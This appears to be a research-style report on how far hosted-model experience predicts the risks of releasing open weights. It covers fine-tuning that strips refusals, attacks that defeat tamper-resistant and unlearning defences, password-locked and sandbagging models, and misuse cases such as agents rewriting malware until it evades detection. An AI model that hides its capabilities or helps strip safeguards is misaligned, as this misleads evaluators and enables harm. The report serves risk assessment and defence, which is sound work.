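Accidental loss of refusals matters because far more people adapt models for honest purposes than for harmful ones. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model on its customer-service records and put the result on its website without knowing that the model will now answer questions its original developer had trained it to decline. Tse and colleagues class this as an accident risk, separate from misuse, and warn that customisation may undo a model's original safety training.

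It also limits the hosted evidence that looked most reliable. The faults that ordinary customers find usually carry over to the downloaded weights, but good behaviour is more easily lost. If a hosted model has responded well in thousands of conversations with suicidal users, that is decent evidence that unmodified copies will too, but adapting a copy may undo the training that produced those responses.

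### When hosted refusals would carry over

A hosted model's record of refusals would be much better evidence about the risks of releasing its weights if the refusals were hard to remove. Researchers have tried to make them so through tamper-resistant training, which aims to make it harder for later fine-tuning to bring out harmful behaviour, often by simulating attacks during training. They usually measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples.

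*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its inventors tried. Other researchers then repeated the attacks on TAR and a similar defence with small changes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) summarises their finding that a different random seed, learning schedule or prompt format was enough to overturn the original conclusions. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Inventors often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result that independent attackers have confirmed is only several hundred steps.

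Tests in 2026 found much the same. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, five of them defended, including one defended with TAR. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general exam, against 0.45 for the ordinary version. Part of that difference came from the model's failure to follow the answer format. They also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none of the defences reliably withstood the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

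Some defences do better against a weak attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps on training data that was 2% harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like that might prevent some accidental losses. But it barely helped against the full attack, which a developer deciding whether to publish the weights has to plan for.

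Better engineering may be unable to overcome some limits. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents theoretical results against defences that try to slow down an attacker's training, and suggests looking at cryptography and model design instead. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so that a defence can only make the attack more expensive. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

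### Filtering the training data

Another approach, data filtering, removes text on hazardous subjects before pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns most of what it knows. If filtering works, the model can't help with dangerous requests because it lacks the knowledge.

Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data makes hosted use more informative about the risks of release. Customers who ask a filtered model about pathogens may get vague or mistaken answers where another model would have refused, and a bad answer from a willing model is much better evidence about its weights than a refusal is. That evidence is also more likely to hold after release, because an attacker who removes the filtered model's refusals still has to teach it the missing biology.

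O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed 8–9% of the documents from the training data because they contained terms associated with biological threats. These filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

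This attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. A determined group could afford many times that much computing. Finding suitable training data may be harder, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

Outside research has begun to qualify this result. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compared how quickly the filtered and unfiltered models gained hazardous knowledge under attack. An easy rearrangement of the stored weights, which left each model's answers unchanged, could eliminate or even reverse the filtered models' advantage. That suggests some of the measured resistance came from how the weights were arranged rather than from the absence of the information. The comparison covered only 293 updates, so it doesn't refute the finding at 10,000 steps, but it does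 show that a long recovery time is weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks the information.

An attacker who has the data withheld from a model's training can undo the filtering completely, at least in one case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied a model that predicts the effects of changes to proteins. Removing viral data from its training made its predictions about viral proteins clearly worse. After further training on the withheld data, it did as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on a mixture of other protein measurements restored only part of the lost performance. So filtering probably gives more protection when the dangerous data are scarce than when anyone can download them.

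Several newer methods try to improve on filtering, though their inventors have mostly tested them on small models, often with ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 13 times as much text to undo this as to undo a leading "unlearning" method, which trains a finished model to forget.
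- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) concentrated the unwanted knowledge in particular parameters and then deleted them. Restoring it took as many steps as with strict filtering.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

Results like these may not hold for frontier models. Casper and colleagues point to gpt-oss, where OpenAI's researchers found one implementation of filtering ineffective. From the evidence so far, Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It may be no use for cybersecurity, where the knowledge needed to attack a system is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it.

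Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data also doesn't stop the model from using that information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. A further defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. They point out that when dangerous information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model may add little. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, so a filtered model may be at a disadvantage even when given the right papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

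## Capabilities that appear only after the weights are modified

If a hosted model attempts a dangerous task and gives a vague or wrong answer, that is better evidence that it lacks the capability than a refusal would be. But training can make a model more able as well as more willing. The host knows only how well the current weights perform, not how well they would perform after someone else spent a week modifying them.

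### Lower and upper bounds

Testing a model with prompts establishes only a lower bound on the worst it can do, and the true worst may be far above that bound for two reasons. First, nobody can try all the prompts, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, which is more than the number of particles in the known universe. Second, people who hold the weights aren't limited to prompts.

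Let *P* be the best performance at some harmful task that any prompt can bring out of a model. Let *M*(*b*) be the best that anyone can get by modifying the weights first, with a budget *b* of money, skill and data. Someone who has the weights can always choose to leave them alone, so

*P* ≤ *M*(*b*) for every budget *b*,

and *M*(*b*) can only rise as the budget grows. A hosted period produces a number at or below *P*. A developer that modifies its own model and then tests it produces a number at or below *M*(*b*), for whatever budget it spent.

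Strictly speaking, the second number is also a lower bound, since someone else might have used the same budget better. It is an upper bound on what real attackers can do only if the developer's attack is at least as good as theirs. Tse and colleagues describe simulated attacks on the weights as giving "tighter upper bounds", which is true only under that condition. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, made a pessimistic version of this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes him as saying that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

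Engineers test things under greater strain than they expect in use, and Che and colleagues give the example of buildings designed to bear several times their expected load. A developer can likewise attack its own weights with more money and expertise than most attackers will have. If the model still does badly at the harmful task, the developer has reason to think weaker attackers would fail too.

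With an unlimited budget, though, somebody could train any set of weights into a strong biology model, just as they could train one from scratch. So *M*(*b*) for an enormous *b* doesn't show whether a particular release is dangerous. The useful question is how much harmful ability a plausible attacker could gain by starting from the released weights.

### Sixteen steps of training

Che and colleagues measured the difference between the two kinds of test on models that had been deliberately altered to suppress their knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested eight versions from each method and one more that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

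They then tried to restore the model's ability to answer biology questions in eleven ways. Five were prompt attacks, which search for text that makes the model answer well, and six were tampering attacks, which change the weights or the intermediate numbers inside the model as it runs. They measured accuracy on the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where guessing earns about 0.25. The table shows the best version from each method, with a separate score out of 1 for how well the model handles ordinary conversation.

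| Model | Biology, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
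| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting did best at removing biology knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact. It lowered the model's biology score by 0.44. The strongest of the five prompt attacks recovered 0.02 of that, or about 5%, while the strongest tampering attack recovered 0.40, or about 91%. Anyone who tested this model only through prompts would have wrongly concluded that it knew almost no dangerous biology.

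The modifications also required little data or computation. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step added more than 25 percentage points. The tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading prompt attacks. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its conversation score shows that this left the model nearly useless.

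The experiment also shows that fine-tuning usually gives a cautious upper estimate of what an unknown prompt could do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, which most of the researchers hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

All 65 models came from one fairly small original model, and Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently. They also knew that the original had the biology knowledge, so their attacks only had to recover a suppressed ability, which is easier than giving a model one it never had.

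### Two models with the same record

Suppose a developer has hosted two models, A and B, for a year, and they give the same answers to every customer request. Both answer questions about growing viruses, but poorly. The developer trained A on ordinary data and then suppressed its knowledge of virology, much as Che and colleagues did. For B, it removed the virology from the data before training.

Someone who downloads A can restore its virology with a few steps of training. Someone who downloads B has to find the missing material and teach it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built held out for up to 10,000 steps, against at most 16 in the attacks above. (The two studies used different models and data, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

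A quiet year of hosting is equally likely with either model, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the probability that the developer has one or the other. If the developer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance its model was like A, it should still think so after one quiet year, or after ten. Testing modified weights would show which model it has in an afternoon, at least if A's virology could be restored as easily as the biology was in those experiments.

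Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built something close to the hypothetical A in order to study it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, they trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. One model with 7 billion parameters could write good code, but without the password it imitated Pythia-1B, a much smaller and weaker model. The researchers made similar models for mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. In principle a customer could have typed the password by chance, but in practice anyone who didn't know it would have been talking to a weak model.

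The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good worked example was often enough to restore most of it. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information. Examples from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

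Some attempts worked less well, and these matter to anyone who wants to use such a test as reassurance:

- On the code explanations, training on good examples never restored the full performance.
- When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its own hidden ability.
- When the researchers had no good examples and could only mark the model's attempts right or wrong, success depended on how good those attempts were to start with. In mathematics the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little for the training to reward.

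A developer testing for a rare and dangerous skill may well lack good examples of it. It could then train its model on mediocre ones, see a modest improvement, and wrongly conclude that the model cannot get much better. An attacker with good examples would get a larger improvement from the same weights.

Later work supports the basic finding. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports positive results from using training to bring out the abilities of models that sandbag, or perform below their real level. Those models were much larger, built from Llama-3.3-70B. But it warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than ones that hold back because of goals they have acquired or how they reason about their situation. Greenblatt and colleagues had a similar worry that the hidden skill in their own models may have been easier to bring out than a natural one, because they had trained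 it in deliberately. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Greenblatt and colleagues also admit that only a few cases are known in which an ability stayed hidden by accident. In one, some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. A sceptic can therefore reasonably say that most models aren't like A, but a developer can produce one that is while trying to make its model safer. If it uses an unlearning method to remove knowledge of virology, and its hosted model then fails every question on the subject, it will think the method has worked.

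### What happened when OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

A and B are extreme cases. For a real frontier model, the best public evidence on how much capability modification adds comes from OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker couldn't have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on one.

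The researchers studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was nowhere near the level of concern. In each domain, they removed the model's refusals and then trained it further, using tools such as a web browser and a command line. They focused on the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

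Training made a large difference to some biology results. On long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically on that weakness.

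OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. o3 is a closed model that the company had rated below High. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on an internal biology test of practical know-how but did worse on the other internal biology tests. On four outside tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though not by much. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser on SecureBio's tests. Its lead was clearest on a new test of troubleshooting real laboratory work, where the unmodified gpt-oss was already ahead of its competitors.

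In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. It had no refusals to remove, because the ordinary model hadn't refused any of these tasks. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. None of the models succeeded without hints in simulated networks, which require a model to chain many steps together. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker working offline might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably wouldn't.

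According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in either domain. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

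These results offer some support for relying on hosted experience. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the missing refusals and the browser, so the additional biology training apparently added less. In cybersecurity, the model failed mostly for general reasons, such as misjudging how long commands would take, misusing its tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early. Ordinary customers encounter such faults every day. A host could have inferred from them that the model was poor at hacking, and the test on modified weights would have confirmed it.

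Only a test that modified the weights could provide this reassurance. Before the test, the claim that further training would add little was a guess, and the record from hosted deployment would have looked the same if the guess had been wrong.

The researchers list several ways in which their test may have fallen short of an upper bound. Their specialist data were limited, and in cybersecurity included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and more elaborate systems of cooperating agents have done better elsewhere. They also didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. On the other hand, few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or a million dollars to spend on one model.

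The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. The researchers modified only their own model, so they underestimated what the others could do and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. That makes the result more reassuring about marginal risk. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases that each seem like a small step could together be dangerous. They also expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach High. Being weaker than o3 was a sensible standard in the summer of 2025, but it is of little use for judging models released a year later.

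### Same base model, much higher scores

The Chinese developer Z.ai has since provided an example in which further training made a large difference in cybersecurity. Its models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, meaning the product of pretraining. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a model after that stage. These are Z.ai's own figures:

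| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (general command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

GLM-5.2 was already good at finding vulnerabilities, and its successor was slightly better. The successor was far better at turning a vulnerability into a working attack, which is harder and more dangerous. GLM-5.2's score of 24.4 was at least 30 points below what that base model could support.

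Z.ai reports that it, too, was surprised by how quickly cyber capability developed as it scaled up post-training. It had the weights, the training data and all its experience with GLM-5.2, and it still didn't foresee how much better the next model would be at attacking software. Watching customers use GLM-5.2 for a few more months probably wouldn't have helped it predict this.

Training helped a lot here but little for gpt-oss. One plausible reason is that Wallace and colleagues gave their model narrow practice at hacking, while its real problem was carrying out long tasks of any kind. Z.ai improved that general skill, as the Terminal Bench scores show, and the hacking improved with it. If so, a project meant only to make an open model a better programmer could also make it a better hacker, a possibility Wallace and colleagues had also anticipated.

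The comparison has weaknesses. On the exploitation benchmarks, Z.ai describes its test settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so different settings may explain part of the gain. Z.ai may also have trained GLM-5.3 from the shared base model rather than from the published GLM-5.2, which would have given it a better starting point than a downloader had. Most importantly, Z.ai has the staff, data and computers of a company that builds frontier models. The figures show that the base model could support much stronger hacking, but not that a typical downloader could have achieved it.

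### Who could do it?

Test results like these mean little unless the attacker is specified. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that developers often leave this vague, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, funding and how long they are prepared to work. Tse and colleagues use a simpler scheme of four actor classes, which is enough to sort the evidence above.

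Ordinary users don't modify weights. They run what they can download and use jailbreaks others have published. On their own, they get roughly what a hosted customer gets, without the filters and monitoring.

The sixteen-step attacks and the password experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so skilled developers with a single machine and publicly available fine-tuning tools could do something similar. This means a great many people can restore a suppressed ability in a small model.

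Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. The attacker OpenAI imagined belongs either at the top of this class or at the bottom of the next, depending on how hard the specialist data is to collect. The highest class consists of well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing are comparable to a developer's own. Only they could expect to repeat what Z.ai did with a model of 753 billion parameters.

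OpenAI assumed an attacker who can do serious post-training but couldn't have produced the original model. This was a good choice, because the release matters most to such people. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it. But an actor in the strongest class, as capable as a frontier developer, could train its own model or start from someone else's weights, so withholding this release wouldn't hinder it much.

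People who train a model further are a small minority of those who download it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is about highly motivated actors. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month. It listed 37 compressed versions, which people make so that a model will run on cheaper hardware, and three fine-tuned versions. There may be other fine-tuned versions that nobody posted, but evidently far more people want to run a model of this size than to train it.

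The need for further training is less reassuring once someone publishes a modified model, because others can use it without doing the training themselves. Suppose a team spends $1 million improving an open model and 10,000 people download the result. The cost works out to $100 per user, and the users only need to know how to run the model or rent a machine that can. Tse and colleagues therefore consider the interaction between the classes more important than any one of them.

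Not every capable group will share its work. An intelligence agency that has trained an unusually good hacking model has good reason to keep it private, and a criminal group may prefer to sell access. The groups most likely to publish are hobbyists who dislike refusals, and companies or researchers who improve a model for respectable purposes and want others to use it. The hobbyists mostly change which requests a model refuses, while the companies and researchers are likely to raise its abilities and may not realise which ones they have raised. With GLM-5.3, for example, a well-resourced developer did the post-training, was surprised by the result, and, after a period of restricted access, published weights that anyone with enough hardware could run.

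## Why misuse seen on a monitored service may not predict unmonitored use

Tests on modified weights can estimate how much a model could help an attacker, but the harm from a release also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and what they attempt. A developer that has hosted the model has records of real people misusing it, but these records may not predict what people would do with released weights, because the hosted users knew, or could have guessed, that the developer might be watching.

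Logging and the threat of a ban keep some people away from a hosted service. Others use it for harmless-looking tasks and do their incriminating work with another tool. Refusals stop some of those who do ask for something dangerous, and the developer rarely finds out what they would have done with an answer. This creates a selection problem, because the recorded cases differ systematically from the unmonitored use you want to predict. Recording more cases doesn't remove that difference if logging, bans and refusals affect the new ones in the same way.

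### What thirty cases leave open

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a model, but only 300 are willing to do so on a service that keeps logs. Refusals stop 80% of the 300, so 60 succeed. The developer detects half of those 60 cases and therefore knows of 30.

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights, and that anyone able to run the model can get a copy that doesn't refuse requests and succeed with it. If 40% of the 1,000 can run it, 400 succeed, more than six times the number who succeeded on the hosted service. If the model is so large that only 5% can run it, 50 succeed, slightly fewer than on the hosted service. The developer saw the same 30 cases before release in both scenarios.

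Even the 50 may understate misuse after release. If the developer keeps its hosted service open after publishing the weights, the 60 people who succeeded there can continue, and some of the 50 may not have been among them.

The developer doesn't know how many would-be misusers there are either. What it sees is the product of that number, the share who accept logging, the share who get past the refusals and the share of successes it detects:

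1,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 30

Many other combinations also give 30. The table keeps the refusal and detection rates fixed and varies the rest.

| Would-be misusers | Share who accept logging | Cases the developer sees | Successes with open weights if 5% can run the model | Successes if 40% can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 30 | 15 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 30 | 50 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 30 | 500 | 4,000 |

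So the 30 cases are compatible with anything from 15 to 4,000 successful misusers. A developer can narrow this range a little using its own service. It can check its logs to see how often the model refuses, and it can hire testers to misuse the service and count how many of them its monitors catch. But counting refused attempts would give the developer more information only about the 300 people who came, not the 700 who stayed away, and the logs don't show who could run the model at home.

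Observed misuse can also fall while the risk of release stays the same. Suppose the developer publicises a wave of bans, and half of the 300 go elsewhere. Of the 150 who remain, 30 succeed and the developer sees 15. Observed misuse has halved, but the same number of people would still succeed with open weights.

The number of people who can run a model doesn't measure how much damage each of them could do. The 5% who can run a very large model probably include the best-funded groups, and 50 such groups may be more dangerous than 400 people with a spare computer.

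### The hackers OpenAI caught in 2024

State-linked hackers seriously misused a monitored service, and OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says the company closed accounts associated with five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft published a parallel report the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024) says the companies also set out principles for dealing with such groups, including blocking their accounts.

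Most of the hackers' requests would have looked ordinary from anyone else. They translated technical papers, looked for errors in code and researched public information. Some requests were closer to an attack. The Iranian group generated text probably meant for targeted phishing emails and researched how malware can avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that its models added little to what such groups could already do with publicly available non-AI tools.

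OpenAI claims that it couldn't have disrupted these groups if the weights had been public. It has an interest in this claim because it sells hosted access, but the claim is surely right about any group that ran its own copy. However, these groups might not have chosen to run the model themselves. People could already download weaker open models at the time, and the hackers still used OpenAI's service.

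OpenAI's finding that its models gave the hackers little help is weaker evidence about the risks of releasing a model's weights. The five groups used models that could still refuse requests, through accounts they could assume OpenAI was able to inspect, so they may have kept their sensitive work elsewhere. The finding is more believable because OpenAI's earlier tests with outside cybersecurity experts reached the same conclusion. Without those tests, the usage records could equally have come from cautious hackers using a more helpful model.

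### A campaign that went ahead without the model

In late 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

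OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the user's other reports, which mention hundreds of operators, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. One report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

If OpenAI had judged its service only by the answers it gave, it would have counted the refusal as a success. It learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user returned for some editing. A more careful user would not have returned, and OpenAI would have seen one refused request without knowing whether he had given up or found another way. In the invented example, the same uncertainty applies to all 240 people whom refusals stopped.

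The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, but it doesn't seem to have been effective. OpenAI found a few videos with single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI may have missed some activity, since the user reported that platforms had quickly removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts. The case shows that misuse can continue after a refusal, but not that an open model made the misuse dangerous.

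### Reading the developers' misuse reports

Developers now publish many such cases. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The most recent large collection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse of Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

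These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible. In 2024, the state-linked hackers were mostly getting help with office work and small pieces of code. By 2026, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had built a system in which AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote detected malware until it evaded them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. If attackers can do this with a hosted model, a developer about to release the weights of a similarly capable model should expect attackers to try the same with it.

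The reports are much worse evidence about how common misuse is. Anthropic warns that its cases aren't typical, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Developers also learn of some cases only through luck or outside help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), about a group of scammers in Cambodia, began with a lead from WhatsApp. Other misusers divide their work between several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it. OpenAI noted that this was becoming more common in 2025.

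Evidence about the damage is often even weaker. OpenAI assessed that one romance scam it disrupted was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify it. Scammers may well exaggerate in reports to their bosses.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if it includes only misuse that the developer could see. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, so misusers who revealed little about themselves are probably missing. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They believe attackers were getting more from AI, but acknowledge that better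 detection may explain part of the rise.

The same study found that 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. Bans could produce a similar pattern. If Anthropic catches someone writing malware and closes the account, it never sees what they would have asked for once they were inside a network. The study doesn't establish how much of the difference is due to bans.

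Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's latest report involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. Yet Guru and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic notes that safeguards greatly reduce what people can do with these models in a cyberattack. Someone who judged only by recorded misuse would count some of the company's most dangerous models among its safest, and would badly underestimate what people could do with their weights outside Anthropic's service.

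### Why many misusers stay with hosted services

Some serious misusers use a monitored service even when they could download a model instead. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators had to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They could have downloaded a capable Chinese model instead. One group even uploaded a report on how it avoided detection on Facebook. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American service, but the risk of OpenAI reading their requests evidently didn't deter them.

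Some attackers avoid personal risk by using someone else's account. Anthropic found criminals who had stolen an API key, the password-like code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitored service is convenient and fairly anonymous for such attackers.

Hosted services also come with useful products. Of the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues, 80% used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets the model write and run programs. Someone who downloads weights has to assemble an equivalent, although Anthropic notes that free hacking frameworks now supply much of what they need.

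If most misusers behave this way, the share who accept logging may be far higher than the invented 30%. The developer's record of attempts would then be fairly complete, and the selection problem would consist mostly of refusals and missed detections. Misusers with the most to lose from exposure are still the most likely to be absent from that record.

### Who can run a large open model

The example also depends on how many people could run the model themselves. A model's parameter count gives a rough idea of the hardware they would need, because a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory and a heavily compressed model takes about half a byte per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. One with 120 billion, like gpt-oss-120b, needs 60 gigabytes, which requires a data-centre chip or an expensive workstation. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion,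 needs about 377 gigabytes, or five chips with 80 gigabytes each. These figures cover only the weights, and running the models takes additional working memory.

Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, said that running and fine-tuning the largest models on consumer hardware was impractical, and it still is. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, the 5% in the example may be more accurate than the 40%, at least for people who would have to buy their own machines.

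But the obstacle shrinks over time. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that the cost of running open models fell six- to fifty-fold in three years. Published weights remain available as costs fall, so a developer that relies on a model's size to keep misusers away should estimate both who can run it on the day of release and who will be able to in a few years.

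People who can't buy the hardware can rent it or send requests to a company that runs the model, and each arrangement leaves different records.

| Where the open model runs | Who could keep records | What the records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's API | That company | The account, the requests and the answers |
| A rented machine | The cloud company | The account, payments and hours of use, but usually not the requests |
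| The user's own machine | Only the user | Whatever the user chooses to keep |

A good deal of open-model use takes place on other companies' APIs. Vercel's gateway passes requests from customers' software to models hosted by many companies. Open-weight models handled 28.4% of its tokens on 24 June 2026 and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Constellation Research cautions that these figures cover a single gateway, not the whole market. They also don't include use on private machines, since those requests never reach a gateway.

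Some private machines are visible because their owners have left them open to the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for machines running Ollama, a program that lets people run open models themselves. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that they found 175,000 over 293 days, and that 23,000 of these accounted for most of the activity. The machines were in 130 countries, with just over 30% in China, and included cloud servers and home computers, according to The Hacker News (2026). SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* contrasts them with hosted services, which have central monitoring and ways of preventing abuse.

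The scan shows that unmonitored use is widespread, but most of it may be harmless, and the scan would miss any private machine that was configured correctly. It also suggests that misusers could avoid buying hardware by finding an exposed machine and using it at the owner's expense.
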